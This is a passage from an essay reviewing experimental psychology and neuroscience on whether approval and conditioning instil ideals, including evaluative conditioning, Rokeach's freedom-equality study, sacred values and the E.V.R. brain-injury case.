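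Page repeated the procedure with 288 students at the University of Nebraska, using the nonsense syllables "yof" and "wuh". He then asked them in detail what they had noticed, and when. He scored each student by the difference between the two syllables' ratings, so that 6 was the largest possible effect in the expected direction and 0 meant no effect. The overall average was 1.37, but nearly all of this effect came from students who had noticed the pattern and had also guessed how the experimenter expected them to rate the syllables. They averaged 4.6. The 18 students who had noticed the pattern without guessing what he expected averaged 0.11, and those who had noticed nothing averaged −0.02.

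This is hard to reconcile with the learning rule that gave liberty a value of 0.88 after 20 pairings with approval. Under that rule, 18 pairings should move almost everyone part of the way, but in Page's experiment a minority moved most of the way and nearly everyone else stayed where they were. The effect was also larger in students he tested late in the semester, when they had learned more psychology and were presumably better at guessing what psychologists want.

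But Page questioned the students after they had rated the syllables, so a student who had really come to like "yof" might have looked back at her extreme rating and concluded that she must have been cooperating. Insko and Oakes had also measured both kinds of awareness a few years earlier, and concluded that guessing the purpose added nothing to noticing the pattern. Page thought they had measured awareness badly. He did not claim that conditioning never changes attitudes, but he thought a short, artificial experiment was a poor way to find out whether it does.

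### How large the effect is and how long it lasts

Hofmann, De Houwer and colleagues (2010), in *Evaluative conditioning in humans*, pooled 214 studies and found that pairing shifted liking by an average of 0.52 standard deviations, which psychologists usually call a medium-sized effect. The results varied widely, and about 70% of the variation reflected real differences between the studies rather than chance. The effect was larger when people knew which things had been paired, and smaller when researchers then presented the neutral thing by itself to produce extinction. If ideals behave like the pictures and words in these studies, liberty should lose some of its appeal when people keep thinking about it and no approval follows.

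But liking can last for a while if people are left alone. *On the Stability of Evaluative Conditioning Effects* reports that people's new likes and dislikes were stable over a week, even though their memory of the pairings faded. The effects depended on people remembering whether something had been paired with good or bad things, but not which ones. The lawyer is in a similar position if she feels that liberty is good but has forgotten the lessons in which her teacher smiled. However, remembering that something was paired with good things may be hard to tell apart from liking it, because people who like something may guess that it was paired with something pleasant. A week is also much shorter than the decades that an ideal may have to last.

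The most recent large review, *Evaluative conditioning interventions* (2025), covers studies that used pairing to change people's existing attitudes or habits. Its meta-analysis of 505 effects from 23,845 people found an average effect of 0.21, less than half of what Hofmann and colleagues had found. Effects were smaller when researchers waited before measuring them. There were also signs that journals had favoured positive results, which would make 0.21 too high, although the studies differed too much to be sure. The review concludes that these procedures are "minimally efficient" at changing attitudes and behaviour.

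The two reviews also disagree about measurement. Hofmann and colleagues found larger effects when people reported their own feelings than on indirect tests, such as how fast someone can sort words, while the 2025 review found the opposite. Indirect tests are harder to fake, so larger effects on them would count against the idea that people are only being polite, but the conflicting results leave that question open.

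The average may be smaller because it is easier to give value to something new than to change the value of something familiar. If so, approval would affect a child first hearing of liberty much more than an adult who already has strong feelings about it. But this is only a guess, because the reviews also cover different procedures and outcomes. The 2025 review found effects on behaviour as well as on attitudes, which is relevant to the sacrifice test, but changing a habit is much less demanding than giving up a job for a principle.

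### Whether people have to notice the pairing

Some psychologists have thought that pairing something with pleasant or unpleasant things can change people's attitudes toward it without their noticing. The best-known evidence came from a 2001 experiment by Olson and Fazio, who asked people to play a security guard and watch for certain targets in a stream of pictures and words. In the stream, one Pokémon character always appeared with pleasant words and images and another with unpleasant ones. People came to prefer the first character, including many who did not report the pattern afterwards.

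Moran and colleagues (2021), in *Incidental Attitude Formation via the Surveillance Task*, repeated the experiment with 1,478 adults. They found a small effect among participants classed as unaware by the original rule, but no effect when they used three other rules.

The original rule counted people as aware only if they correctly described both pairings in answer to open questions, so somebody who had noticed only the character with the pleasant pictures counted as unaware. Kurdi, Hussey and colleagues (2022), in *Unaware Attitude Formation in the Surveillance Task*, reanalysed the data from the 12 laboratories. Depending on the rule, the share of people who counted as aware ranged from 7.6% to 47.9%. When they separated the partly aware from the fully unaware, they found that the partly aware accounted for the apparent effect. They also doubt that questions at the end can show what people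 noticed at the time, since people may forget, misunderstand the question or want to finish quickly.

Byrnes's account is compatible with this failure because it doesn't require unnoticed learning. On his view, the student has to be thinking about liberty when the teacher smiles, and she will often notice the connection. But the result removes one argument for a simple, automatic process. If people change their attitudes only when they notice a pattern, they may be reasoning from it. Someone who notices that a character always appears with nice things could conclude that the character is meant to be nice. This is closer to Carruthers's view that believing that something is good gives it value.

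### Praise as a reward or as information

The same question arises about praise. When a teacher says "good," the student may enjoy the praise and repeat whatever came before it. Or she may learn from it that the teacher thinks well of what she just said.

In *Verbal Reinforcement of Attitude* (1965), Insko had interviewers telephone students in Hawaii and ask for their opinions about holding a local festival, Aloha Week, in the spring. The interviewers said "good" to some students whenever they favoured the idea and to others whenever they opposed it. About a week later, the students answered a question about the festival in a questionnaire given in class, and their answers still leaned towards the opinion the interviewer had praised. The study is more relevant than most conditioning experiments to what happens when approval stops, because the interviewer was no longer there to please and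 a student who only wanted a pleasant telephone call had no reason to keep up the opinion. However, the opinion was only about a festival, the study followed it for only about a week, and the students gave up nothing by holding it.

Insko and Cialdini later proposed that praise works partly because it reveals what the interviewer thinks. Ostrom and Goldstein (1970), in *Reinforcement and prior information in the judgment of others' attitudes*, tested whether people infer an interviewer's opinion from his praise, using 90 women at Ohio State University. Each woman met a friendly man who was secretly working for the researchers, and read a questionnaire in which he seemed to share most of her opinions. He then interviewed her about pay television from behind a partition, saying "good" either to her favourable answers or to her unfavourable ones. The women inferred his opinion from what he praised,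 even when they had already seen a questionnaire in which he took the most extreme position possible on the subject.

So people treat praise as information, at least about the person who gives it, but it may also act as a reward. These two roles would lead to different patterns of learning. Suppose a student starts out not knowing whether her teacher approves of liberty. She assumes that a teacher who approves would praise a remark in favour of it nine times out of ten, and that one who disapproves would do so one time in ten. The table compares her confidence that the teacher approves, calculated by Bayes' rule, with the value that "liberty" would gain under the earlier learning rule. The figures are illustrative.

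| Times praised | Learned value of "liberty" | Confidence that the teacher approves of it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.99 |
| 10 | 0.65 | Almost 1 |
| 20 | 0.88 | Almost 1 |

After two remarks, she has learned nearly all she can about her teacher from praise, but "liberty" has gained less than a fifth of its possible value. An experimenter could therefore keep praising people after they know what he thinks. If their attitudes keep changing, the praise does more than inform them. Page's results fit the right-hand column better, because his students tended to show nearly the full effect or none. But they were learning what an experimenter wanted, and had little reason to care about a nonsense syllable.

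### What people mean by praise when they give it

Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019), in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, approached the question from the teacher's side. They begin with the example of a dog whose owner wants it to walk along a path to the house without trampling the flowerbeds. She gives it a biscuit for every step in the right direction. The dog will soon reach the house if it takes the biscuits as a sign of what she wants, but if it wants as many biscuits as possible, it will do better to keep walking a few steps forward and going back, without ever going inside.

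An owner who saw biscuits purely as incentives would avoid creating this loop. She could save the biscuit until the dog reached the house, or punish backward steps heavily enough to cancel the rewards. Ho and colleagues asked 39 people online to train a series of cartoon dogs, each of which took a single step. After each step, participants chose a response on a scale from a mild electric shock, through scolding and praise, to a few treats. The researchers also asked which combinations of rewards and punishments a dog would find worthwhile overall, to check whether participants were creating loops that they themselves thought a dog would find worthwhile.

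Of the 39 people, 36 created at least one such loop. In one six-step loop, the dog went up the path, came back down through the flowerbeds and returned to where it started. People's responses to those steps added up to an average reward of 1.2, where a single treat was worth 1, so the dog would have gained reward by repeating the loop.

The scale mixed typical incentives (treats and shocks) with typical messages (praise and scolding), which might have confused people. Ho and colleagues repeated the experiment with 80 people, giving half a scale with only physical rewards and punishments and half a scale with only praise and scolding. This made almost no difference, as 36 of 40 people in the first group created a loop and 35 of 40 did in the second. In further experiments, people still used rewards mainly as signals when they trained a dog that improved over time and artificial learners that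 actually responded to the feedback.

Of the first 39 people, 15 rewarded correct steps and punished wrong ones, but another 16 did something the researchers had not expected. They rewarded almost any step onto the path, even in the wrong direction, and seemed to be telling the dog where it was allowed to be. A learner who treats praise as a message therefore still has to work out whether it means that the step was correct or only that the place is allowed.

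Teachers of ideals may praise in the same way. Suppose a teacher praises every speech in favour of liberty. A student who wanted only praise would keep making speeches, and perhaps lapse now and then so that the teacher could praise her for supporting liberty again. She would have little reason to do anything risky for it. The teacher presumably expects her to understand that the speeches should lead to action.

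These experiments show what people expect of learners, but not how learners take praise. Sarin, Ho and colleagues (2021), in *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference*, come closer to studying how people receive feedback. They report that people interpret what a punisher is trying to convey, and expect a harmless punishment that conveys a message to work as well as a harmful one.

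*How we learn social norms* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reviews how newcomers learn a community's rules and gives feedback a similar role. A smile or a frown corrects the newcomer's prediction about how to behave, and adopting the rule as one's own is a separate, later stage. A person could therefore learn a rule perfectly without ever adopting it, much like the lawyer's colleague, who knows exactly what other people admire.

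None of this refutes Approval Reward, because Byrnes doesn't think praise is rewarding in the way food is either. On his account, people are rewarded by the thought that someone important thinks well of them, so they have to interpret praise before they can enjoy it. A teacher's smile can both show the student what the teacher values and make her feel good. Supporting the approval account would require evidence that the good feeling has an effect beyond that of understanding the message, and these experiments did not look for it.

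### Rokeach on freedom and equality

Milton Rokeach, a social psychologist at Michigan State University, studied the ideals of freedom and equality themselves, rather than names, syllables or pay television. His *Long-Range Experimental Modification of Values, Attitudes, and Behavior* (1971) describes a session that took less than an hour and seemed to affect some students' behavior more than a year later.

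The students first ranked 18 values, including freedom, equality, happiness and a comfortable life, by importance to them. The control group then went home. The others saw how earlier students at their university had ranked the same values, with freedom near the top and equality much lower. Rokeach's message, as described in *Attitude Change and Values* (Brown, 1972), was that students who ranked freedom high and equality low valued freedom for themselves more than for other people. The participants also saw that supporters of the civil rights movement tended to rank equality higher than its opponents did. They had their own rankings in front of them and could compare them with all this.

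When Rokeach asked the students to rank the values again, weeks and then months later, those who had received the message had moved equality and freedom up more than the control group had. This result alone would not have convinced Page, because the message made it obvious which answer the researchers preferred, and the students might have remembered that answer.

The better evidence comes from how the students responded to two letters from the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP), the American civil rights organisation, inviting them to join for a small fee. The first arrived some months after the session and the second about a year later. Neither mentioned the experiment. Most students in both groups ignored the letters, but those who had received Rokeach's message were more likely to respond.

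This result bears on all three tests, which is rare. Someone who wanted only to please Rokeach had no reason to answer a letter that seemed unconnected to him, and most of the students' friends would never have known who answered. The effect also lasted for months. Joining cost money, but the sacrifice was so small that a student could have paid the fee just to feel better about himself briefly.

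It is less clear what changed the students. Nobody praised them, so Insko's kind of reinforcement was not involved. Rokeach thought people change when they become dissatisfied with themselves, and these students had just discovered that their values did not fit their view of themselves as decent and consistent. Byrnes could accept this and add that the dissatisfaction comes from imagined disapproval. A student who sees himself as selfish is seeing himself as other people might, and he can feel better about that picture by caring more about equality. If he already admired civil rights activists, learning that they prized equality would also give him a person-first reason to take pride in valuing it.

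Two other explanations do not involve approval. The message included an argument that connected equality with freedom, which the students already valued, so equality may have gained some of freedom's appeal, just as a principle gains appeal when someone connects it to justice for the oppressed. Or the students may have come to believe that they had underrated equality, and that belief alone may have made it more attractive, as Carruthers would expect. To separate these explanations, researchers could give some students the argument without the insult, and give others the same unflattering comparison applied only to people those students did not care about. If the argument worked equally well alone, self-image would explain little of the effect.

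Rokeach did not divide beliefs from wants as sharply as Byrnes does. According to Hollen's *Value Change, Perceived Instrumentality, and Attitude Change*, Rokeach treated values as part of a person's system of beliefs, and a belief could be any proposition that someone might preface with "I believe that". Hollen studied whether changing a value would also change people's attitudes to things they saw as a means to it. If it does, someone who came to care more about equality should also think better of a policy that promotes it, even without hearing anything new about the policy. The weighted sum would predict this, since a plan gains value from the valued things it involves.

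Rankings also can't show how much a student cares about anything on the list. Two students might both put freedom first, though one would go to prison for it and the other would give up almost nothing. And because a student can move equality up only by moving something else down, a higher rank might mean that he has come to care less about a comfortable life. For these reasons, we learn more from the NAACP letters than from the rankings, even though the NAACP asked for so little.

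### Strong values with few reasons behind them

Rokeach could change how students ranked equality with a short message partly because many of them may never have thought much about why they ranked it where they did. In *Values as Truisms* (1998), Maio and Olson argued that people often haven't thought much about the reasons for their values. They compared values to *truisms*, beliefs that nearly everyone in a culture shares and hardly anyone questions, so people have few arguments ready for them.

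Maio and Olson asked people to rate how important certain values were to them, write down their reasons, and then rate the values again. Having to think of reasons led people to change their ratings, which should have made little difference if they already had a good supply of arguments. In a further experiment, Maio and Olson gave some people supporting arguments beforehand, and these people's ratings did not change in the same way.

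This finding is expected if ideals get their force from years of approval, since approval makes an idea attractive without supplying an argument for it. It also resembles Mill's warning that analysis can dissolve artificial moral associations. But it fits Carruthers's view equally well, because a child who believed her teachers when they said that equality was good would also have few reasons for her belief. The finding does weaken theories that people usually adopt their ideals by working out that they are right.

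People can hold a value strongly even when they have few reasons for it. Many people who would struggle to explain why they shouldn't betray a friend still wouldn't do it. Maio and Olson asked people to rate the importance of values but did not ask them to give anything up, and a small change in a rating may not affect behavior at all. Their results are therefore more relevant to where values come from than to any of the three tests.

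### Approval and outrage online

Social media are a natural place to study approval because each post shows a public count of likes and shares. In *How Social Learning Amplifies Moral Outrage Expression in Online Social Networks* (2021), Brady and colleagues used software to detect moral outrage in millions of Twitter posts and followed individual users over time. When a user's outraged posts received more likes and shares than usual, that user tended to express more outrage afterwards. The researchers also ran experiments in a simulated social network where they controlled the feedback, and approval again led people to express more outrage.

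The study also found that users matched the habits of the people around them. In politically extreme networks, where outrage was common, users responded less to the likes their own posts received. This makes more sense if users partly learn from likes what is acceptable, since they hardly need likes for that when they can see it all around them. If likes worked only as a reward, they should be just as welcome in these networks as elsewhere. Alternatively, the users who joined these networks may already have been the most committed, and would have been outraged whatever anyone thought.

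Outrage at an injustice is often a sign that someone cares about an ideal, but Brady and colleagues measured what people posted, not how much they cared. Much earlier, Verplanck's *The Control Of The Content Of Conversation* applied reinforcement principles to statements of opinion in everyday conversation. Such reinforcement could make people voice their opinions more often without making them care more about anything.

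*Modelling Spirals of Silence and Echo Chambers* (2022), by Banisch, Gaisbauer and Olbrich, presents a mathematical model in which social rewards change whether people voice their opinions but not the opinions themselves. The model has two groups with opposite opinions, and each person learns only how rewarding it is to speak. Agreement gives a reward of 1 and disagreement gives −1, and a small fixed amount may also be subtracted for speaking. People update the reward they expect for speaking by the same learning rule that gave "liberty" its value, and the more they expect, the more likely they are to speak.

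If one third of the population holds the minority view and everyone mixes at random, members of the minority meet more opponents than allies. Some learn to keep quiet, so the rest meet even less support when they speak, and they fall silent too. But if minority members are connected closely enough to one another, they get enough support to keep talking, and the majority can fall silent instead. Nobody has changed their mind, but an observer who judged by what people said would think that opinion had swung dramatically.

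The model assumes fixed opinions, so it cannot show that approval leaves real people's values unchanged, but it does show that Brady and colleagues' results could arise without any change in values. To test whether approval had made Twitter users care more about justice, researchers would have to observe what they did when no one could "like" it, such as whether they gave anonymously to a cause they had posted about, and whether they still gave after their followers had lost interest. Someone who had learned only that outrage is popular should post about the cause but not give anonymously.

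People who often express an ideal may come to see themselves as people who hold it. A waiter who tells his friends that no money could make him grovel has one more reason to be ashamed if he does. Approval might therefore change what people say before it changes what they want, and a study lasting only a few weeks could miss the second change.

### Affection that depends on conduct

Parents' approval usually starts earlier and matters more than strangers' approval online. In *The Emotional Costs of Parents' Conditional Regard* (2004), Assor, Roth and Deci asked college students how much their parents' affection had depended on behavior such as helping others, controlling their feelings and doing well at school. They also asked how the students now behaved in those areas, and why.

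Students who described their parents' affection as more conditional were more likely to do what their parents had wanted, but they tended to feel internally compelled to do it. They reported guilt and shame when they failed, only brief satisfaction when they succeeded, and more resentment towards their parents. In a second study, of mothers and their grown-up daughters, mothers who remembered such treatment from their own parents reported some of the same ill effects, yet they tended to treat their daughters similarly.

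The students described an inner pressure to help people, which can operate when no parent is watching. The mothers' memories suggest that this pressure may also outlast childhood, although the researchers did not follow anyone from childhood to adulthood. It is less certain that the students wanted to help anyone. A student who helps only to escape shame is seeking relief, much as the waiter may refuse to crawl because he can't bear the thought of how he would look. By that standard, conditional approval had made the students feel strongly compelled to help without making them care about other people's welfare for its own sake.

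All this evidence comes from people's own reports, collected at one point in time. Students who already felt guilty and resentful may have remembered their parents as colder than they were. Parents may also have made their affection more conditional in response to difficult children, or passed on a tendency to guilt through their genes. A study that observed parents directly, and measured years later what their children did when they thought nobody was watching, would be much more informative.

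Still, the pattern complicates the prediction from blocking that a reserved teacher should pass on ideals better than one who approves of everything. Conditional approval may teach a child more clearly what to value, but on Byrnes's account its effect also depends on whether the child sees the person who gives it as a friend. A daughter who resents her mother enough may start to enjoy her mother's disapproval, and may give up her mother's ideals for that reason.

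## Evidence from brain imaging, brain injury and psychopathy

The experiments on praise left it unclear whether people enjoy approval or only learn from it. Brain imaging offers another way to find out, because if approval is a reward, the brain should respond to it much as it responds to other rewards. Most of the studies use functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures changes in blood oxygen that follow neural activity. fMRI can show that a region becomes more active when someone receives praise, but not that this activity makes the person value anything.

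### Reputation and money in the striatum

Izuma, Saito and Sadato (2008), in *Processing of social and monetary rewards in the human striatum*, scanned 19 people on two days. On the first day, participants gambled for small sums by picking one of three cards. They then filled in personality questionnaires and introduced themselves to a video camera, believing that others would judge them on both. On the second day, participants saw their own photographs with words describing the impressions they had supposedly made. The researchers had chosen the words in advance so that everyone received the same amount of praise. They also showed participants the impressions that other people had supposedly made, to check whether pleasant words are enjoyable whoever they describe.

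A good reputation activated parts of the striatum that overlapped with those that responded to money. But each point in an fMRI image covers many neurons, so praise and money could activate different neurons that lie side by side. Wake and Izuma (2017), in *A common neural code for social and monetary rewards*, reanalyzed the same data to check. They trained a program to tell, from the pattern of activity in part of the striatum called the left caudate nucleus, whether someone was winning a lot of money or none. On the scans from the second day, this program distinguished high praise from no praise 59.9% of the time, where guessing would have given 50%. A program trained on praise distinguished winning from not winning 55.3% of the time. However, the patterns for praise and money correlated at only 0.07, and in the left putamen, another part of the striatum, they did not match significantly.

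Recordings from single neurons in monkeys make a shared code look less likely. Monkeys will give up some juice to see a picture of a high-ranking monkey, so researchers can measure how much they value the picture. *The role of the striatum in social behavior* (Báez-Mendoza and Schultz, 2013) reviews a study that recorded from the front of the striatum during such choices. Most of the neurons that responded to reward responded to only one kind, either juice or pictures, though the direction of the monkeys' eye movements might explain part of this. The approval account could hold in either case, since separate neurons for praise and money could still feed into a single valence.

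None of this shows that approval is innately rewarding. The striatum also responds to winning yen, which nobody is born wanting, so the response to praise could be learned in the same way. The theory of social reinforcement predicts this for a child like Nell, who learns to value approval because it comes with food and comfort. Poore, Pfeifer and colleagues (2012), in *Prediction-error in the context of real social relationships modulates reward system activity*, explicitly call money a conditioned reward. They told 17 people in long-term relationships what their partners supposedly thought of them, on qualities such as kindness. A dopamine region in the midbrain became more active when the partner's opinion was better than expected, and less active when it was worse. The opinions came from someone who mattered to the participants, and the activity changed as a prediction error should, but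 the brain would produce the same signal for a reward it had learned to want.

Evidence about development could help more. In one study that Báez-Mendoza and Schultz describe, a good reputation did not increase striatal activity in autistic people. They think autistic people are probably less sensitive to social rewards, which could reflect an innate difference or a childhood in which other people's company brought less pleasure. *Your smile won't affect me* reports an association between a mother's antipathy towards her child and the way the child's brain responds to rewards in adulthood. This could reflect learning, but early hostility might also damage an innate system. In rodents and primates, rearing conditions have lasting effects on the anatomy of the striatum.

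### Disagreement as a learning signal

If approval is a reward, disagreeing with a group might feel like losing one. Klucharev, Hytönen and colleagues (2009), in *Reinforcement learning signal predicts social conformity*, asked volunteers in a scanner to rate the attractiveness of women's faces, then showed them a group's supposed rating of each face. When the volunteers rated the faces again, their ratings moved towards the group's. According to the review *The neuroscience of social conformity*, disagreement with the group increased activity in the rostral cingulate zone, which responds to conflict, and reduced it in the nucleus accumbens, a part of the striatum that responds to expected reward. The larger these changes in activity were, the more likely people were to change their ratings.

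*How the Opinion of Others Affects Our Valuation of Objects* (Campbell-Meiklejohn, Bach and colleagues, 2010) found something similar with music. The ventral striatum was more active when people received a token for a song they preferred than for an alternative. It was also more active when two expert reviewers shared their preference than when both preferred the other song.

Some of the evidence is causal. Klucharev and Shestakova (2012), in *Neurological signatures of social influence*, report that people conform less after magnetic stimulation of the posterior medial frontal cortex, the area that responds to disagreement. This suggests that the area contributes to conformity but doesn't show what it contributes. Joiner, Piva and colleagues (2017), in *Social learning through prediction error in the brain*, note that some researchers interpret such signals, especially those from the cortex,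 as responses to a violated expectation or to anything that stands out. On that reading, the results fit Byrnes's theory no better than they fit Theriault, Young and Barrett's theory that people avoid surprising others.

People may also follow a group because they think it is probably right. *Distinct neurocomputational mechanisms support informational and socially normative conformity* tried to separate this motive from the social one by having people exchange advice with both humans and computers. Activity in the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex tracked accuracy-driven conformity with either kind of partner, but tracked socially driven conformity only with humans. Since the same region tracked both kinds of conformity, its activity alone can't show which motive someone had.

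Mauter and Liljeholm (2026), in *Reward and Imitation in Social Conformity*, tested whether agreement is a reward without using brain imaging. They reasoned that if it is, a colour that appears whenever people agree should become more attractive, as in evaluative conditioning.

Researchers put 359 people online into groups of three. In each round, all three chose between two abstract shapes, then saw one another's choices and what each shape paid. The shapes also took on a colour that depended on the result, such as one colour for winning when everybody agreed and another for winning alone. In the first of the two studies, people were more likely to stick with a losing shape if all three had chosen it than if both of the others had rejected it. They came to like the colours that went with winning money, but did not come to prefer those that went with agreement. A model in which people copy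 one another also fitted their choices better than a model in which agreement is rewarding.

The effect of money on the colours was small, though, and did not appear in a group who played for charity, so the test might have missed a weak social reward. Agreeing with strangers about shapes is also very different from winning their approval, because the players had little reason to think better of someone for picking the same shape. On Byrnes's account, an unimportant stranger's opinion matters little anyway. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence against the argument that people conform because agreement is rewarding than against Approval Reward.

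Some conformity is probably just for show. In *Distinctive Roles of Medial Prefrontal Cortex Subregions in Strategic Conformity* (Kim, Kim and Kim, 2023), people shifted their preferences towards those of a superior more in public than in private. At least part of that shift was therefore instrumental by the no-audience test.

### Positions that people refuse to sell

People easily change how they rate a face, but they refuse to trade some commitments, which researchers call *sacred values*, for money or other material benefits. In *The price of your soul*, Berns, Bell and colleagues (2012) studied these values by offering people money to sign away their positions.

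The study had 43 adult participants, 32 of whom were in a scanner for the first part. Participants first read 124 statements one at a time, ranging from "You are a Pepsi drinker" to "You are willing to kill an innocent human being". The statements formed 62 pairs of opposites, and participants next chose the statement in each pair that was true of them. They learned only after the scan that they could sell their answers. For each answer, they could name a price between $1 and $100 or refuse to sell. A roll of two ten-sided dice then set the offer. If the offer was higher than their price, they received the money offered and had to sign a document stating the opposite of what they had chosen. Berns and colleagues counted an answer as sacred if the person refused to sell it.

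Participants put 58.6% of their answers up for sale on average, though one person offered only 8.1% and others offered all of them. Most either asked for $1 or refused to sell. They hardly ever sold answers about the sanctity of human life, especially children's lives. When 28 of those scanned repeated their choices 6 to 14 months later, they gave the same answer for 96.4% of their sacred values. They said they had decided by right and wrong for 73.2% of these values and 27.8% of the answers they had been willing to sell.

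The brain data come from the first stage, when people only read the statements. Statements they later refused to sell produced more activity in the left temporoparietal junction, which earlier studies had linked to moral judgement, and in the left ventrolateral prefrontal cortex, which helps people retrieve rules. People who were more active in churches, political parties and other organisations tended to show a larger difference in the prefrontal region. Statements they were willing to sell produced more activity in parietal areas involved in weighing costs and benefits. The orbitofrontal cortex and the striatum, which usually track how much people value things, did not respond more to either kind. Berns and colleagues conclude that people retrieve sacred values as rules rather than calculating their worth.

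This is hard to reconcile with the idea that ideals motivate people because reward has become attached to a concept. If it had, the values people hold most strongly should produce the strongest response in brain regions that track value. The weighted sum also implies that a large enough bribe would change anyone's decision. The lawyer's decision to take the speaker's case was close, so a fairly modest bribe should have changed her mind. A rule against selling out would explain much better why some people refuse to name any amount.

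Defenders of the reward account have several answers. One is that the researchers' comparison could have hidden a difference in valence. They combined people's responses to the statement they had chosen and to its opposite, which can cancel out because valence can be negative. Suppose "You are not willing to kill an innocent human being" is worth 0.9 to someone and the opposite statement is worth −0.9. The two average 0, and so do two statements about soft drinks worth 0.1 and −0.1. A region that tracked valence perfectly could therefore show no difference between sacred and ordinary values. The amygdala did respond more to statements that people had rejected and would not accept for money than to all the others. Berns and colleagues interpret this as arousal at the thought of violating a sacred value.

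Interpreting the scans also means inferring what people were thinking from which regions were active, which is risky when a region has more than one function. The temporoparietal junction is also active when people think about what others believe. Byrnes could suggest that participants were imagining how they would look to someone they admire, and the scans don't rule this out.

Even if people do retrieve a rule, something has to make them follow it, as a 2013 post on the Common Currencies blog argues about the study. A person can do only one thing at a time, so a sacred value that affects behaviour has to compete with money, and the two need some kind of force in common. On the reward account, the rule could get that force from its own learned valence. A larger offer also doesn't have to make selling more attractive. If the lawyer thinks of the money as a bribe, each extra dollar may make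 the thought of taking it worse, which a weighted sum could capture by giving "being bought" a separate value. But this answer has the same weakness as Byrnes's treatment of righteous anger, because he can explain away almost any refusal by adding another concept.

The auction was also a weak test of sacrifice. Someone who asked for $1 could expect about $50 for an answer, but participants received only the average over all 62 answers, so refusing to sell one reduced their payment by about 80 cents. They also had to sign the document for the researchers, who were therefore a kind of audience. Berns and colleagues argue that a higher limit would have changed little, because few people asked for prices close to $100. Those prices are reasonable evidence about how people would respond to an offer of $150, but much weaker evidence about an offer large enough to pay off a mortgage.

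### Willingness to fight for a cause

Later studies examined people whose ideals might lead them to make much greater sacrifices. Hamid, Pretus and colleagues (2019), in *Neuroimaging 'will to fight' for sacred values*, scanned 30 men from Barcelona's Pakistani community who supported Lashkar-et-Taiba, the militant group behind the 2008 Mumbai attacks. Each man rated how willing he was to fight and die for six values he held sacred, such as a ban on caricatures of the Prophet Muhammad, and for six he did not. Ratings for sacred values averaged 6.59 out of 7. When rating sacred values, the men showed less activity in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, the inferior frontal gyrus and the parietal cortex than when rating the others. The researchers link these regions to calculating costs and consequences.

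The weighted sum is consistent with this result, because attention also affects a plan's value. Someone ready to die for a cause may love it no more than his neighbours do but think much less about dying.

An earlier study by much the same team makes the brain data harder to interpret. Pretus, Hamid and colleagues (2018), in *Neural and Behavioral Correlates of Sacred Values and Vulnerability to Violent Extremism*, scanned 38 young men of Moroccan background who had said they would use violence to defend jihadist causes or help others to do so. Sacred values produced more activity in the left inferior frontal gyrus, which the researchers took as a sign that the men were retrieving rules to follow. In the later study, the team took less activity in the inferior frontal gyrus as a sign that people were ignoring costs. The two studies may have picked up different parts of this large gyrus, but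 a theory that can explain both more and less activity there gets little support from either result.

The Moroccan study also tested the effects of social exclusion. Before the scan, each man played an online game of catch with three players who had Spanish names. Half of the men received the ball only twice in 30 throws. These men became more willing to fight and die for values that had not been sacred to them, and their brain responses to those values were more like their responses to sacred ones. Because the researchers decided who was left out, this is evidence that exclusion itself strengthened the men's stated commitment. On the approval account, a man rejected by one group might come to care more about the approval of another, but the experiment can't distinguish this from anger at being excluded.

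Their community's approval also seemed to matter to some of the men in the Pakistani study. The researchers told them, falsely, that their community was on average less willing than they were to fight for certain values. When this information concerned sacred values, the men who were more sensitive to their peers' opinions showed more activity in part of the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex. Hamid and colleagues suggest that peers may be able to change how people defend a sacred value even when they can't change the value itself.

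Moving a cursor to "extremely willing" requires no sacrifice, so none of these ratings passes the sacrifice test. Prison is a more serious test of whether commitment persists. *What Sustains Wars* (2025) describes a study in 35 Spanish prisons that asked inmates how closely they identified with their group and its main value now, and how closely they had at sentencing, on average more than four and a half years earlier. Jihadists remained as committed to both as before, while members of violent gangs became less so, even though the prisons had separated both groups from their comrades. The jihadists' persistence fits an ideal that can motivate people without continued approval from those who taught it. However, believers who think God is watching can still seek his approval in prison, and that approval matters most to them.

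### A patient who knew what to do

Brain injuries can provide causal evidence that scans of healthy people can't. If someone loses an ability after damage to a region, the region probably contributed to that ability. The most relevant injuries affect the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, one of the brain's valuation regions.

Eslinger and Damasio described the best-known modern case in 1985. E.V.R. was a successful accountant, married with children, when surgeons removed a tumour pressing on both frontal lobes, along with some of the surrounding tissue. He recovered well and still scored far above average on intelligence tests. But then he went into business with a man others had warned him about, and lost his savings. He lost several jobs because he was late and disorganised. His marriage ended, and a second one, which his family had advised against, soon ended too. He also struggled with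 small decisions. To choose a restaurant, he might discuss each one's seating, menu and atmosphere at length, drive round to see how busy they were, and still not decide.

In *Preserved access and processing of social knowledge in a patient with acquired sociopathy* (1991), Saver and Damasio tested whether E.V.R. had lost his knowledge of how people should behave. They asked him to think of solutions to awkward social situations, predict the consequences of various actions, and reason about moral dilemmas, such as whether a man may steal a drug to save his wife's life. He did at least as well as healthy people. In *Descartes' Error* (1994), Antonio Damasio describes a patient called Elliot whose history closely matches E.V.R.'s. After listing plenty of sensible options in one of these tests, Elliot remarked that he still wouldn't know what to do.

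This looks like belief without motivational pull. In Byrnes's terms, the injury seems to have spared the world-model and damaged the value estimator, or the connection between them. The case therefore supports the view that knowing and wanting depend on partly separate systems. The damage also explains why E.V.R. had trouble choosing restaurants, since the same system would evaluate both moral ideals and everyday options. Because his impairment was so broad, he is an imperfect match for the lawyer's colleague, who is indifferent only to free speech.

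The case provides very little evidence about where ideals come from. E.V.R. might have acquired his values through approval, through believing his parents or through an innate norm system, and the damage could have weakened their influence whichever was true. Carruthers, for example, could say that the injury stopped E.V.R.'s belief that something is good from making it attractive to him. Damage from tumours and surgery also crosses the boundaries between brain regions, so researchers can't be sure which part of it mattered.

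Some such patients also make abnormal moral judgements. Koenigs, Young and colleagues reported in 2007 that people with damage to this region were unusually willing to approve of directly harming one person to save several others. They still knew general moral rules, but the damage seems to have changed some of the judgements in which a strong emotional reaction usually matters.

### Injury before the rules are learned

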